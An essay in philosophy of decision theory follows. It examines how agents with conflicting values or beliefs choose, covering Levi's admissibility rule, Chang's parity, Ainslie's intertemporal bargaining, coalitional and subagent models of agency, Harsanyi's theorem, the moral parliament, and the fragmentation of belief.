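The choice of A follows on any ordinary understanding of security, but the choice of D depends on whether Unsurething compares prizes or colours. Levi has him compare distinct prizes. If he compared colours instead, he would take C, because the second-worst colour would pay $1 million under C and nothing under D. C also has a slightly lower chance of winning nothing, 89 per cent against 90. Levi's model permits the common choices, but it yields them only with a tie-breaker that ignores the prizes' probabilities.

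### Whether the tie-breaker is a hidden preference

If Unsurething reliably takes the safer option, a critic may say that he simply prefers safety and should count it in his utilities. Levi answers that security matters only when expected utility gives no verdict. The two accounts can lead to different choices. Suppose Unsurething becomes sure that $5 million is worth at least 1.2 to him. B is then worth at least 1.01, and every permissible function ranks it above A. Levi's rule requires him to take B, even though it might leave him with nothing. Someone who valued safety for its own sake might well give up such a small gain to keep it.

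The tie-breaker is therefore not an ordinary preference, but it lets Unsurething's choice depend on a payoff that he will get either way, which the sure-thing principle was meant to rule out. He plays safe when the white balls pay $1 million and goes for the larger prize when they pay nothing. Levi keeps the principle for preferences but lets choices depart from it. Yet the principle was attractive as advice about what to do, since such a payoff seems irrelevant to the decision.

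*Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* raises a similar concern about the Ellsberg problem, in which the conflict lies in the agent's credences. In the usual version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the prize is $100, the expected payoff is about $33 for red and anywhere from $0 to $67 for black. It is about $67 for "black or yellow" and anywhere from $33 to $100 for "red or yellow". If the agent's set of credences covers the whole range, both bets in each pair are admissible.

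That makes the common choices permissible, but it does not explain why people firmly favour them, so Levi again appeals to security. The paper calls such a rule very plausible but argues that it departs from expected utility theory by more than giving up a complete ranking. The Allais case supports this, because anyone who accepts Levi's defence of Unsurething must accept that a payoff common to both options can affect a rational choice, which is much of what Allais wanted to show.

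### How much admissibility leaves open

Without a tie-breaker, Unsurething may choose either A or B, and either C or D. How much freedom an agent has under Levi's rule depends on how many functions she counts as permissible, and someone who counted nearly all of them could justify nearly any choice. Levi wants agents to keep an open mind about functions they have no grounds to exclude, which tends to enlarge the set. But the lawyer-clarinettist has already settled much of what she values, so she may not choose the original law job over the same job with $1,000 more, or take a third job that is worse than law by every standard she cares about. Levi's rule leaves her free only where her values conflict, and she has no basis there for a stricter rule.

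Levi's rule can also be stricter than it looks. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of her two contracts goes in which of two sealed envelopes, and someone then adds $1,000 to the left one. Caspar Hare has discussed cases of this kind. Each envelope is equally likely to hold either contract, so the left one is better by the value of the bonus on every one of her utility functions, and the rule requires her to take it. Yet she knows that if she could see inside both envelopes, she would not prefer the left one, whichever contract it held.

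Taking the bonus seems right, because she has no information that favours the other envelope. But it means giving up the plausible principle that she need not prefer an option if she would have no preference for it no matter how the facts turned out. Doody's broader result in *Hard Choices Made Harder* is that, when the values of outcomes may be incommensurable, no decision theory can satisfy a handful of constraints that each seem plausible. Levi's rivals will therefore have to give up something too.

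### Options that are on a par

Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, who had already lost a son to the war. Sartre held that no values existed in advance to guide him, and that his decision would settle the matter. Levi denies that the decision settles it. If the young man leaves, he still has a duty to his mother, even though he has acted against it. He need not think that leaving was for the best, and perhaps he should regard the conflict as unresolved.

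In *Hard Choices* (2017), a paper that shares its title with Levi's book, Ruth Chang thinks that a choice of this kind can be rational because of how the options compare. She argues that two options can compare in a fourth way, besides one being better than, worse than, or exactly as good as the other. In her example, someone chooses between lemon sorbet and apple pie on taste alone. Adding whipped cream would improve the pie but, like the $1,000 added to the law job, would not settle the choice. Chang says that such options are on a par, whereas many philosophers conclude that they cannot be compared. She distinguishes parity from the other relations by two features of the difference in value between the options.

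| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

The sorbet and the pie are both delicious, so they are similar in value, but they are delicious in such different ways that they are not equal in value. A thimbleful of sorbet would be worse than a generous slice of pie. Josh Gert has challenged the claim that parity is a distinct relation. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang replies to him and argues that giving each option a range of values cannot represent parity.

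Parity matters to Chang because she thinks people choose careers and partners as rational agents. If one option is better, they should choose it, and if two are equally good, they may toss a coin. If two options could not be compared at all, she argues, people could not use reason to choose between them. It seems wrong to toss a coin over a career or to treat the choice as beyond reason.

Chang advises the woman to commit or drift. She can commit to some feature of one job, such as spending her days making music, and so create a new reason to take it. She may then have most reason to join the orchestra, although someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to practise law. She can create such a reason only when her other reasons leave the options on a par, so she cannot will herself a reason to commit murder. She may instead drift into law because it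 will please her parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks people shape who they are by committing.

*Reflections on the Reasonable and the Rational in Conflict Resolution* (Chang, 2009) extends the idea to conflicts within a society. Most theories of social conflict look for an answer that is fair, legitimate or faithful to individual preferences. Chang instead looks at how the conflicting values compare, and suggests that they can compare in the same way for a society as for a person. It may then be rational for the society's members to deliberate about what kind of society they should be. She calls this response self-governance and considers it reasonable in a liberal democracy. A town divided over whether to preserve its old harbour or build houses there might decide to be a place where young families can afford to live. However, a person whose values conflict makes her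 own commitment, whereas residents who wanted to keep the harbour may feel that their neighbours have made it for them.

Philosophers also dispute whether parity exists. One of Chang's arguments for it, the chaining argument, starts with an option that is clearly worse than its rival, such as playing the clarinet badly for small change instead of practising law. We then imagine improving that option in tiny steps until it becomes the orchestra job. The first option is comparable with law, so if no tiny step can make a comparable option incomparable, the orchestra job is comparable with law too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, likens this to the argument that no pile of sand is ever a heap, because adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. If "comparable" is vague, Chang's argument probably makes the same mistake. If it is precise, Elson thinks her argument either assumes its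 conclusion or will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

Another explanation is that it is vague which option is better. Chang replies in *Selected Publications* that people can remove vagueness by stipulation, as when an airline fixes the height at which a child counts as tall. She argues that a stipulation about a hard choice, however, leaves something unresolved. This seems true of the woman, who would gain nothing by announcing that "better career" will mean law. But this point supports Levi's description of her at least as well as it supports parity.

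Parity by itself also gives her no more guidance than a preference gap does. The guidance comes from her commitment, and someone who believes in gaps could also accept that commitments create reasons. Suppose she joins the orchestra, and the law firm repeats its offer a month later. If she committed herself to music, she has a new reason to refuse, but Chang allows her to withdraw the commitment at any time. If she chose as Levi describes, with her values still in conflict, law is as admissible as before, and she may accept unless changing her mind repeatedly would leave her worse off.

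## The view that an agent is a coalition of bargaining parts

Some people repeatedly change their minds in a predictable pattern. A man resolves at breakfast not to drink that evening, drinks, and regrets it the next day. Levi would look for a conflict among the standards by which one agent judges his options. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, finds a conflict between the man's present and future selves, who want different things and must bargain with each other. Other writers describe bargaining between parts that exist at the same time, such as one that wants security and one that wants music. On all these bargaining accounts, an agent's choices are deals among its parts, and its coherence depends on what kind of deal they can make.

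### Present and future selves

Ainslie starts from experiments on how people and other animals value delayed rewards. The value of a reward falls with its delay by the formula

value now = value if immediate / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose a drink is worth 60 to the man when he can have it at once, a clear head one day later is worth 100, and k is 1 per day.

| Time until the drink | Value of the drink | Value of the clear head |
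|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/12 = 8.3 |
| Half a day | 60/1.5 = 40 | 100/2.5 = 40 |
| None | 60 | 100/2 = 50 |

He prefers the clear head until the last half day, when he switches to preferring the drink. If he discounted both by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, as standard economic models assume, the ratio of their values would stay the same and he would never switch.

Ainslie compares the man's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but all do badly if everyone cheats. Tonight's self most wants to drink now and have the later selves abstain. But the man can see that tonight's choice is evidence about what he will do on other nights. If he expects the next three nights to go like this one, he is choosing between four drinks and four clear heads. The drinks are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 to him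 now and the clear heads 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, which is just enough to keep him sober.

Ainslie takes willpower to be this habit of treating each choice as a test case. He thinks academic writers often confuse such resolve with suppression. The habit is vulnerable to excuses. If the man persuades himself that his birthday doesn't count, he is back to comparing 60 with 50. A lapse without an excuse is worse, because it lowers his expectation of staying sober on any night, and that expectation was his reason to abstain. Ainslie thinks some addicts have broken so many resolutions that they can no longer make one they believe. He reads Alcoholics Anonymous's advice to stay sober one day at a time as a way for a person with little trust in himself to restart the bargaining.

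The evidence for this view is suggestive. People chose the larger, later reward more often when experimenters pointed out that their present choice might predict their later ones, though less often than people who had to commit to a whole series of choices at once. In another experiment, alcoholics drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo, and those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt craving whether or not the punch contained any. So a belief can set off a loss of control, but a learned association between drinking and wanting more would explain that as well as a broken bargain would. Ainslie grants that processes which feed back on themselves are hard to test, and calls the evidence from brain imaging rudimentary.

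"Bargaining" is also a slightly loose word here, because tomorrow's self can't make a counter-offer or punish tonight's self, who will be gone. The man keeps his resolution because of a prediction about his own behavior. Still, no part of him stands above the competing motives and decides between them. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006), Ainslie calls the ego an emergent property of an internal marketplace and compares the will to the "will" of nations. Ainslie's man has only a truce among his motives, whereas Korsgaard's constitutional model gives reason the authority to govern them. That truce can make him rigid, since someone who treats every dessert as a test case may never be able to enjoy one.

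### Two selves choosing one flat

Parts that exist at the same time could bargain in a fuller sense, and *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) uses this idea to explain a well-known oddity in how people choose. Two flats have the same rent, but flat A is near better schools and flat B is closer to work. In typical experiments, about half of people choose each. The experimenters then add a third flat, C. If C is worse than B in both respects but still closer to work than A, most people choose B, which psychologists call the attraction effect. If C is closer to work than B but has the worst schools of the three, B becomes the middle option and most people again choose it, which is called the compromise effect.

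A chooser with one complete ranking would not do this. If she thinks A and B are equally good, adding C can't make B better than A. De Clippel and Eliaz instead model the chooser as two selves, one caring about the commute and one about schools. Each self gives a flat one point for every available flat it ranks below that one. The chooser then picks the flat whose lower score is highest. In the table, the commuting self's score comes first.

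| Flats available | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | | Either |
| With C worse than B in both respects | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | B |
| With C closest to work and worst for schools | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | B |

Economists call this rule fallback bargaining because it selects the option two negotiators would reach if each started with a favourite and both moved down their lists in step until they agreed. If C is worse than both A and B, it adds a point to each flat's scores and the tie remains, so a new option can break the tie only if it changes the two flats' scores unequally. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that this is the only rule that produces both effects and meets some further conditions, such as treating the two selves alike.

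The model predicts a choice where Levi's theory leaves the agent free. If a second law firm offers the lawyer-clarinettist a slightly worse job than the first, she should now choose the first law job, because her security-minded part ranks the orchestra last and her musical part ranks it only one place above that job. This may not be a wise way for her to choose. Counting places on a list is reasonable for two people who cannot compare how much each of them cares. But a single chooser usually has some idea of how much schools matter to her, and a landlord who knows that she counts places can steer her by showing her a flat nobody would want.

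### A committee in which every member has a veto

What an agent already has can affect its choice as much as the available options do. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes someone who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese and likes pizza with both toppings best. If he has pepperoni he won't swap it for mushroom, and if he has mushroom he won't swap it for pepperoni. He isn't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap either way. No single utility function over toppings describes him, but a committee of two does. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and either can veto a trade that is worse by its own standard.

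| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the committee starts with cheese, it accepts whichever topping a trader offers first and keeps it until someone offers both toppings. Its preferences contain no cycles, so nobody can charge it for a series of trades that returns it to where it started.

Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. The structure of the options determines how many members the committee needs. Mathematically, this is the same unanimity rule for a set of utility functions that Levi's opponents use. Wentworth adds that the present situation stands unless every member agrees to change it.

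He extends this to preferences that depend on a person's history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. If we treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, these preferences are no longer circular. Similarly, two financial markets with the same prices may respond differently to an offer because different traders hold the wealth, and the traders will never vote to redistribute it.

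The veto model describes institutions better than it describes people. Readers of *Why Subagents?* suggested that unanimity describes an unusually unified mind, and that in most people, groups of motives compete until one side wins. Another reader replied that only the parts strong enough to block a particular decision need to agree. Wentworth's model also leaves out uncertainty. A sequel, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argues that the members would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

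### Harsanyi's theorem and the cake

Once lotteries come in, there is a famous result about what a fully coherent coalition would look like. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955 by applying the Pareto condition to risky choices, as *Fair Utilitarianism* explains. The Pareto condition requires the whole to prefer A to B whenever every part does. Harsanyi's theorem uses a version that also covers ties: if every member finds A at least as good as B, so must the whole. Suppose the members maximise expected utility, share the same credences, and form a whole that also maximises expected utility. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, gives the conclusion as a formula. The whole's utility function must be

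U = b + a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … ,

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the members' utilities, b is a constant, and none of the weights a₁, a₂ and so on is negative.

The theorem assumes that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the whole is too, so the whole's utility can depend only on its members' expected utilities. The whole, like each member, values a fair coin toss between two results at the average of its values for them. The rule that turns the members' utilities into the whole's must therefore preserve averages, which makes it a weighted sum plus a constant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding up people's well-being, a step that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted. The theorem does not determine the weights. Utility numbers alone don't let us compare one person's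 gain with another's, so the members have to settle the weights in some other way.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks that real coalitions should not take this form. In *Coalitional agency* (2024) he proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that bargain over how the agent will develop. In 2025 he explained his objection to Harsanyi's picture with an example. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each values twice as much cake exactly twice as much. They want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities.

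If the whole cake is worth 1 to each of them and Alice gets a share x, the merged agent's utility is aₐx + a_b(1 − x), where aₐ is Alice's weight and a_b is Bob's. This is highest when whoever has the larger weight gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division has the same utility, and the merged agent would give Bob the whole cake if doing so produced one extra crumb. Alice and Bob might both want the merged agent to care about fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities cannot express that concern.

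### Preferring to toss a coin

John Nash proposed that the parties instead choose the deal with the highest product of gains, where each party's gain is what it gets beyond what it would have without an agreement. With this rule, nobody needs to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. If we measured Alice's gains in units half the size, every product would double and the same deal would still have the highest one.

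Suppose that Alice and Bob can't cut the cake, and that neither gets any if they fail to agree.

| Arrangement | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake to Alice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cake to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

A coalition that ranks arrangements by the product of its members' utilities can strictly prefer a fair coin toss between two arrangements to either arrangement. An expected utility maximiser never does, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two arrangements' utilities, which can't be higher than both.

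The coalition also violates the independence axiom directly. It prefers the fair coin, which has a product of 0.25, to giving Alice the cake, which has a product of 0. The axiom requires it to keep that preference when each option is mixed half and half with giving Bob the cake. But mixing the coin with giving Bob the cake leaves Alice a one-quarter chance and Bob a three-quarters chance, for a product of 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. Mixing giving Alice the cake with giving Bob the cake is just the fair coin again, with a product of 0.25, so the coalition now prefers this second mixture.

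Ngo takes his case against the axiom from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who argues that a rational coalition may break it for the sake of fairness. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob's preference for Boston is stronger. Bob also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which would be wonderful for him and about as good as Boston for her. They have to decide where to go if the job falls through. The numbers below are one set that fits the example.

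| Plan | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

They would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options. But when they have an 80 per cent chance of going to California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does so well out of the plan. This violates independence, because the chance of California is the same in both plans and so should not affect the choice between Boston and Atlanta.

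Garrabrant rejects the obvious objection that someone could exploit them. Suppose the job falls through and a stranger offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they now preferred Boston, they would be paying to undo their own plan. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because Bob's share of the bargain was the chance of going to California, and he keeps to the agreement even though that didn't happen. Garrabrant thinks they should do the same even if they had never discussed a fallback, provided they can work out what they would have agreed to.

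A defender of the independence axiom can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. Moving to Boston after promising Alice a move to Atlanta is worse than moving to Boston without having made that promise. This reply is better here than in the Allais case, because a broken promise is a real difference between the outcomes. It is less convincing when the couple never made a promise but would have made one. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depends heavily on the axiom. Dropping it for the coalition also removes one of Harsanyi's premises, so the coalition can respect unanimity without maximising a weighted sum of its parts' utilities.

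### Whether the parts would hand over power

Critics of Ngo answer that sensible parties would end up maximising a weighted sum of their utilities anyway. The parties should want an efficient bargain, one that they couldn't change to benefit one of them without hurting another. We can plot every achievable pair of expected utilities on a graph, with Alice's on one axis and Bob's on the other. Because Alice and Bob can toss coins to choose between deals, the achievable pairs form a region with no dents. An efficient bargain lies on the edge of that region, and through any point on the edge we can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives a pair of weights, and the bargain maximises the sum with those weights.

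The cake is a difficult case because the best achievable pairs of utilities lie on a straight line, so with equal weights every division ties. Such cases may be rare. If each person values a second slice less than the first, with utility equal to, say, the square root of their share, then cutting the cake in half maximises the equally weighted sum. Each half is worth 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while giving one person the whole cake yields only 1. Even in the original case, someone whose utility is proportional to their share has no reason to complain about a half chance of the whole cake, since it is worth as much to them as half the cake.

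The critics can also answer Garrabrant's example of the couple. A single agent that counted Alice's gains three times as heavily as Bob's would score California at 16, Atlanta at 13 and Boston at 9. It would go to California if it could and to Atlanta otherwise, as the couple plan to, without breaking any axiom. It couldn't also prefer Boston to Atlanta when California was never a possibility, because that requires weighting Bob's gains more heavily than Alice's. So a coalition that bargains once, over a plan for everything that might happen, can behave exactly like an expected utility maximiser. It looks incoherent only if we compare the bargains it would strike in different circumstances.

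Ngo answers that the parties may not be able to trust one another. In a marriage, it might be most efficient for one partner to make every decision while giving proper weight to the other's interests. The other partner would be foolish to agree, because whoever holds all the power has no further reason to honour the deal. So each keeps control of some decisions, even if their choices are sometimes inconsistent. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. The parties also have to ask one another what they want, and a weighted sum gives them a reason to exaggerate. In the equal-weight version of the cake deal, where the cake goes to whoever is cheaper to supply, each party has a reason to lie about the costs, and whoever learns they will get no cake has a reason to walk away.

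Ngo therefore thinks that parties should bargain over procedures that each does best by following honestly. In the oldest example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Parties could also divide the decisions, vote, or take turns at random. Tossing a coin once to decide who rules forever is fair, but the loser has a strong reason to break the agreement.

A lasting say in decisions also protects the parties against changes they can't foresee. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose chief goal is for his soul to go to heaven, but who comes to believe that neither souls nor heaven exist. A fixed formula that still gave this goal its old weight would be useless to him. He has to drop the goal or replace it with a successor, such as avoiding torment in this life, and in Ngo's picture the goals negotiate over such changes. However, letting many parts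 weigh in on every decision has drawbacks, which Ngo compares to the way organisations decay as their departments become entangled.

The argument from trust is strong for groups, whose members can lie or seize control. It also fits Ainslie's drinker, whose evening self alone decides whether to drink. Ngo asks what would make a promise to one's past self binding, and suggests that someone who breaks promises to his earlier selves can hardly expect his later selves to keep their promises to him. The argument applies less clearly to the lawyer-clarinettist, because she doesn't have to give either of her values irrevocable control and can consult both again next month.

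### The moral parliament

Parties who can't hand over power can still trade. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that dividing a good evenly may be wasteful if one party values it much more, since that party could take all of it and pay the other. The parts of a person have no money, but one part can give way on one decision in return for getting its way on another.

The philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord apply this idea to people who are unsure which moral theory is right. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts helping the poor first and 0.4 in one that puts animals first, and she has to decide where to donate and whether to eat meat. On the first theory's own scale, a win for it is worth 10 on donations and 1 on diet. On the second theory's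 own scale, a win for it is worth 4 on donations and 10 on diet.

Under majority rule, the first theory's delegates would win both votes and have no reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord instead let a randomly drawn ballot decide, so a theory with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. Without a deal, the first theory's delegates can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.6, and the second's 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.6. If both sides agree to vote for the poverty charity and a vegetarian diet, each gets 10.

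The woman never has to decide how many units of poverty relief equal one unit of animal suffering, as she would if she maximised a weighted sum of the theories' values. But Ngo notes that delegates have a reason to abuse the method by opening with extreme demands, so that the others will offer them concessions to back down.

### Whether the parts are agents

The delegates are a device for working out what a person should do, and nobody thinks they exist. The selves in some of the other models may also be only a device. De Clippel and Eliaz show when an observer can describe a chooser as if she had two selves, and how far her choices reveal the selves' rankings. The proofs apply equally well to two people choosing together, so the choices alone can't establish whether one mind or two produced them.

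Wentworth goes further and bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with one another. His committee result gives little support to this, because a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular, including those of a man who keeps his pepperoni out of habit, when no part of him cares about mushrooms.

Ngo's subagents are more substantial, since they understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He finds this plausible for something like a whole worldview, but increasingly doubtful for smaller parts. If every agent were a coalition of agents, the division would never end, so he stops at parts with very narrow jobs, such as picking up a cup within the next second, where the difference between an agent and a reflex hardly matters.

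One of Ngo's critics doubts that even substantial parts would stay distinct, and cites the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that cooperate so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour by treating it as one animal. Ngo can reply, following Roelofs, that a whole and its parts may both be agents. But then treating the parts as agents has to explain something about the colony's behaviour that treating the whole as one agent does not.

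Strategic behaviour would be the best evidence of that. Members of a committee hide information, make threats and trade votes, and nobody could explain what the committee does without mentioning these tactics. Ainslie's drinker shows some of this when he tells his friends that he has given up, so that ordering a drink later will embarrass him. He is acting against a later self he expects to disagree with. The lawyer-clarinettist does none of this. Her wish for security can't bluff her love of music, because she is aware of both and knows everything that either could use against the other. One part of her could keep something from another only if she didn't always have access in one situation to what she knew in the previous one.

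## The view that a mind is divided into separate compartments

People often fail to use in one situation what they know in another, like the man who knew the bridge was closed but told a visitor to come that way. Philosophers who defend fragmentation hold that each of a person's compartments, or fragments, is consistent, and that different situations call up different fragments. On this view, a person can hold contradictory beliefs for years without noticing. This is mainly a theory of belief, and it doesn't help much with the lawyer-clarinettist's conflict of values.

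The standard example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose someone believes both that a street runs east–west and that it doesn't. The first belief implies that either the street runs east–west or the moon is made of cheese. The second belief rules out the first alternative, so the moon is made of cheese. Lewis drew no such conclusions from his own contradictory beliefs. Some logicians would block the argument by rejecting its last step, but Lewis kept classical logic and attributed his restraint to the way he stored his beliefs.

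| Belief | First fragment | Second fragment |
|---|---|---|
| The street runs roughly east–west | Yes | |
| The railway runs roughly north–south | | Yes |
| The two are roughly parallel | Yes | Yes |

Neither fragment contains a contradiction, so nothing absurd follows from either. Lewis could have reached an absurd conclusion only by combining premises from both, and he did not use both at once. He counts a person as believing whatever is true according to at least one fragment, so he believed each of the three sentences but not all three joined by "and". Someone whose beliefs are fragmented can even believe two things without believing their conjunction. When Lewis put the three sentences together, he immediately changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

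Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to solve a more general problem in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He treated believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true, and he represented a belief state as the set of possible situations it leaves open. The consequences of a person's beliefs hold in all of those situations, so this account implies that she believes every consequence, but real people often miss some. Stalnaker proposed that a person can be in several belief states at once. She believes whatever at least one of them entails, and she can discover something new by combining two of them.

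This doesn't explain mathematical discoveries. A mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so each belief state already includes it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz pointed out in 2004 that Stalnaker had to add a second explanation, in which the mathematician learns some other kind of information, such as what a formula means.

### Information for one task but not another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare memory to a phone book. A book sorted by number contains the same listings as one sorted by name, but only the first lets a reader quickly find out whose number she has. Similarly, most English speakers know how to spell "dreamt" but struggle to think of a word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo therefore describe a person's beliefs with an access table, which pairs each kind of task with the information she can immediately use for it.

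One of their examples is a witness to a crime. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face. If we say she believes the criminal had a beard, we will wrongly expect a beard in the sketch. If we say she believes he had none, we will wrongly expect her to pick beardless men. If we say she is unsure, we will wrongly expect her to hesitate.

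We have to link each of her beliefs to a task to distinguish her from a second witness, who picks beardless men from line-ups and has the artist draw a beard. If we said only that she believes both things, that would be equally true of the second witness, even though the two behave differently.

| Task | First witness | Second witness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the criminal | He had a beard | He had no beard |
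| Helping with a sketch | He had no beard | He had a beard |

In the version of the model that Elga and Rayo prefer, each row contains credences, and a person chooses rationally if she maximises expected utility according to the row for her current task. Suppose the first witness has a credence of 0.9 that the man had a beard when she looks at faces and 0.1 when she helps the artist, and that getting the beard right has a utility of 1 and getting it wrong 0. When she looks at faces, picking a bearded man has an expected utility of 0.9 and picking a beardless one 0.1. When she helps the artist, these figures are reversed. She therefore maximises expected utility by picking a bearded man and by helping the artist draw a beardless one, although no single set of credences could justify both choices.

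The same information can also be available for doing something but not for talking about it. A cyclist usually starts a right turn by steering left. Competent cyclists all do this, but most describe the opposite when they explain how to turn.

### Why a limited mind needs compartments

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that any creature with a memory like ours needs compartments. A person can actively think about only around six items at a time, while her long-term memory has no practical limit. She can reason only from the beliefs she is actively considering, so she has to find the right ones quickly. Searching all her beliefs would take too long, and searching at random would rarely turn up anything useful. She therefore has to store related beliefs together and search only where the answer is likely to be.

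A person whose mind is divided in this way will miss connections between beliefs stored in different compartments. Cherniak describes a man called Smith who holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that flames ignite petrol, but he needs light and has filed matches under light sources for this purpose. Scientists make the same kind of mistake. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds left clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot meant the bacteria weren't growing. They seem to have filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

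Larger compartments would reveal more of these connections but take longer to search. Very small ones are quick to search, but the person will often look in the wrong one. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." His argument shows that people need some compartments, but not that the ones they have are the best possible.

Even if a person could call all her beliefs to mind, she could not check that they were consistent by going through every possibility. The obvious method is a truth table, which has a line for each way of making the basic sentences true or false. Ten sentences need 1,024 lines, and each further sentence doubles the number. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it ran for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, it would check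 about 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A human being has far more than 138 beliefs, but even 138 logically independent ones would need 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, so the computer would not finish.

Truth tables are slow, and faster methods often exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, checking consistency in basic logic is one of the NP-complete problems, which most experts think no method can solve efficiently in every case. But efficient methods do exist for some restricted sets of sentences, such as those made up entirely of simple facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". So Cherniak's figure supports the claim that people can't guarantee their consistency in general, but it doesn't excuse every contradiction. Lewis's three beliefs would have needed a table of only eight lines, and he lacked only an occasion to consider them together.

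Cherniak therefore requires a rational agent to remove some but not all of her inconsistencies. He sets a higher standard for the beliefs she is considering, because she can correct beliefs only while she is considering them. His position also gives a simple answer to an old puzzle about a person who believes that at least one of her beliefs is false. She is almost certainly right, but adding this belief guarantees that her beliefs can't all be true. Adding it would be absurd if she had only two other beliefs, but Cherniak thinks she loses almost nothing by adding it to many thousands of beliefs that are probably inconsistent already.

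Philosophers dispute how low the minimum can go. Cherniak says it depends on which inferences a particular creature finds feasible. Simon Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* defends the contrary view that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. This would set a firmer minimum, but a creature with those abilities could still need compartments.

Andy Egan argued in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that division can be useful even to a mind with unlimited processing power. He starts from the idea that perception is sometimes wrong and sometimes produces beliefs before we can check them. Suppose a woman glimpses a stranger in the street and for a moment takes him for her brother, who is in Australia. If all her beliefs adjusted at once to fit the new one, she might give up her well-founded beliefs about his flight and yesterday's phone call. If the new belief stays in a separate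 compartment for a while, her other beliefs survive and she can use them to correct it.

The argument applies only to minds that work this way. A mind that checked each perception before believing it would not need the protection, though it might react too slowly to a car coming round the corner.

### Compartments and bargaining parts

Subagents that bargain, like the delegates in a moral parliament, have to know something about what the others want, whereas compartments are not in contact and have nothing to trade. Lewis's final belief that the street ran northeast–southwest resembles a compromise because it lies halfway between his two earlier directions, but he could have checked it against a map and found it wrong. There is no comparable way to check whether the woman should value security or music more.

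Conflicting beliefs and conflicting preferences also need different remedies. A shared memo may be enough to resolve a conflict between a company's two price forecasts, but offices that want different things still have to bargain after they are brought together.

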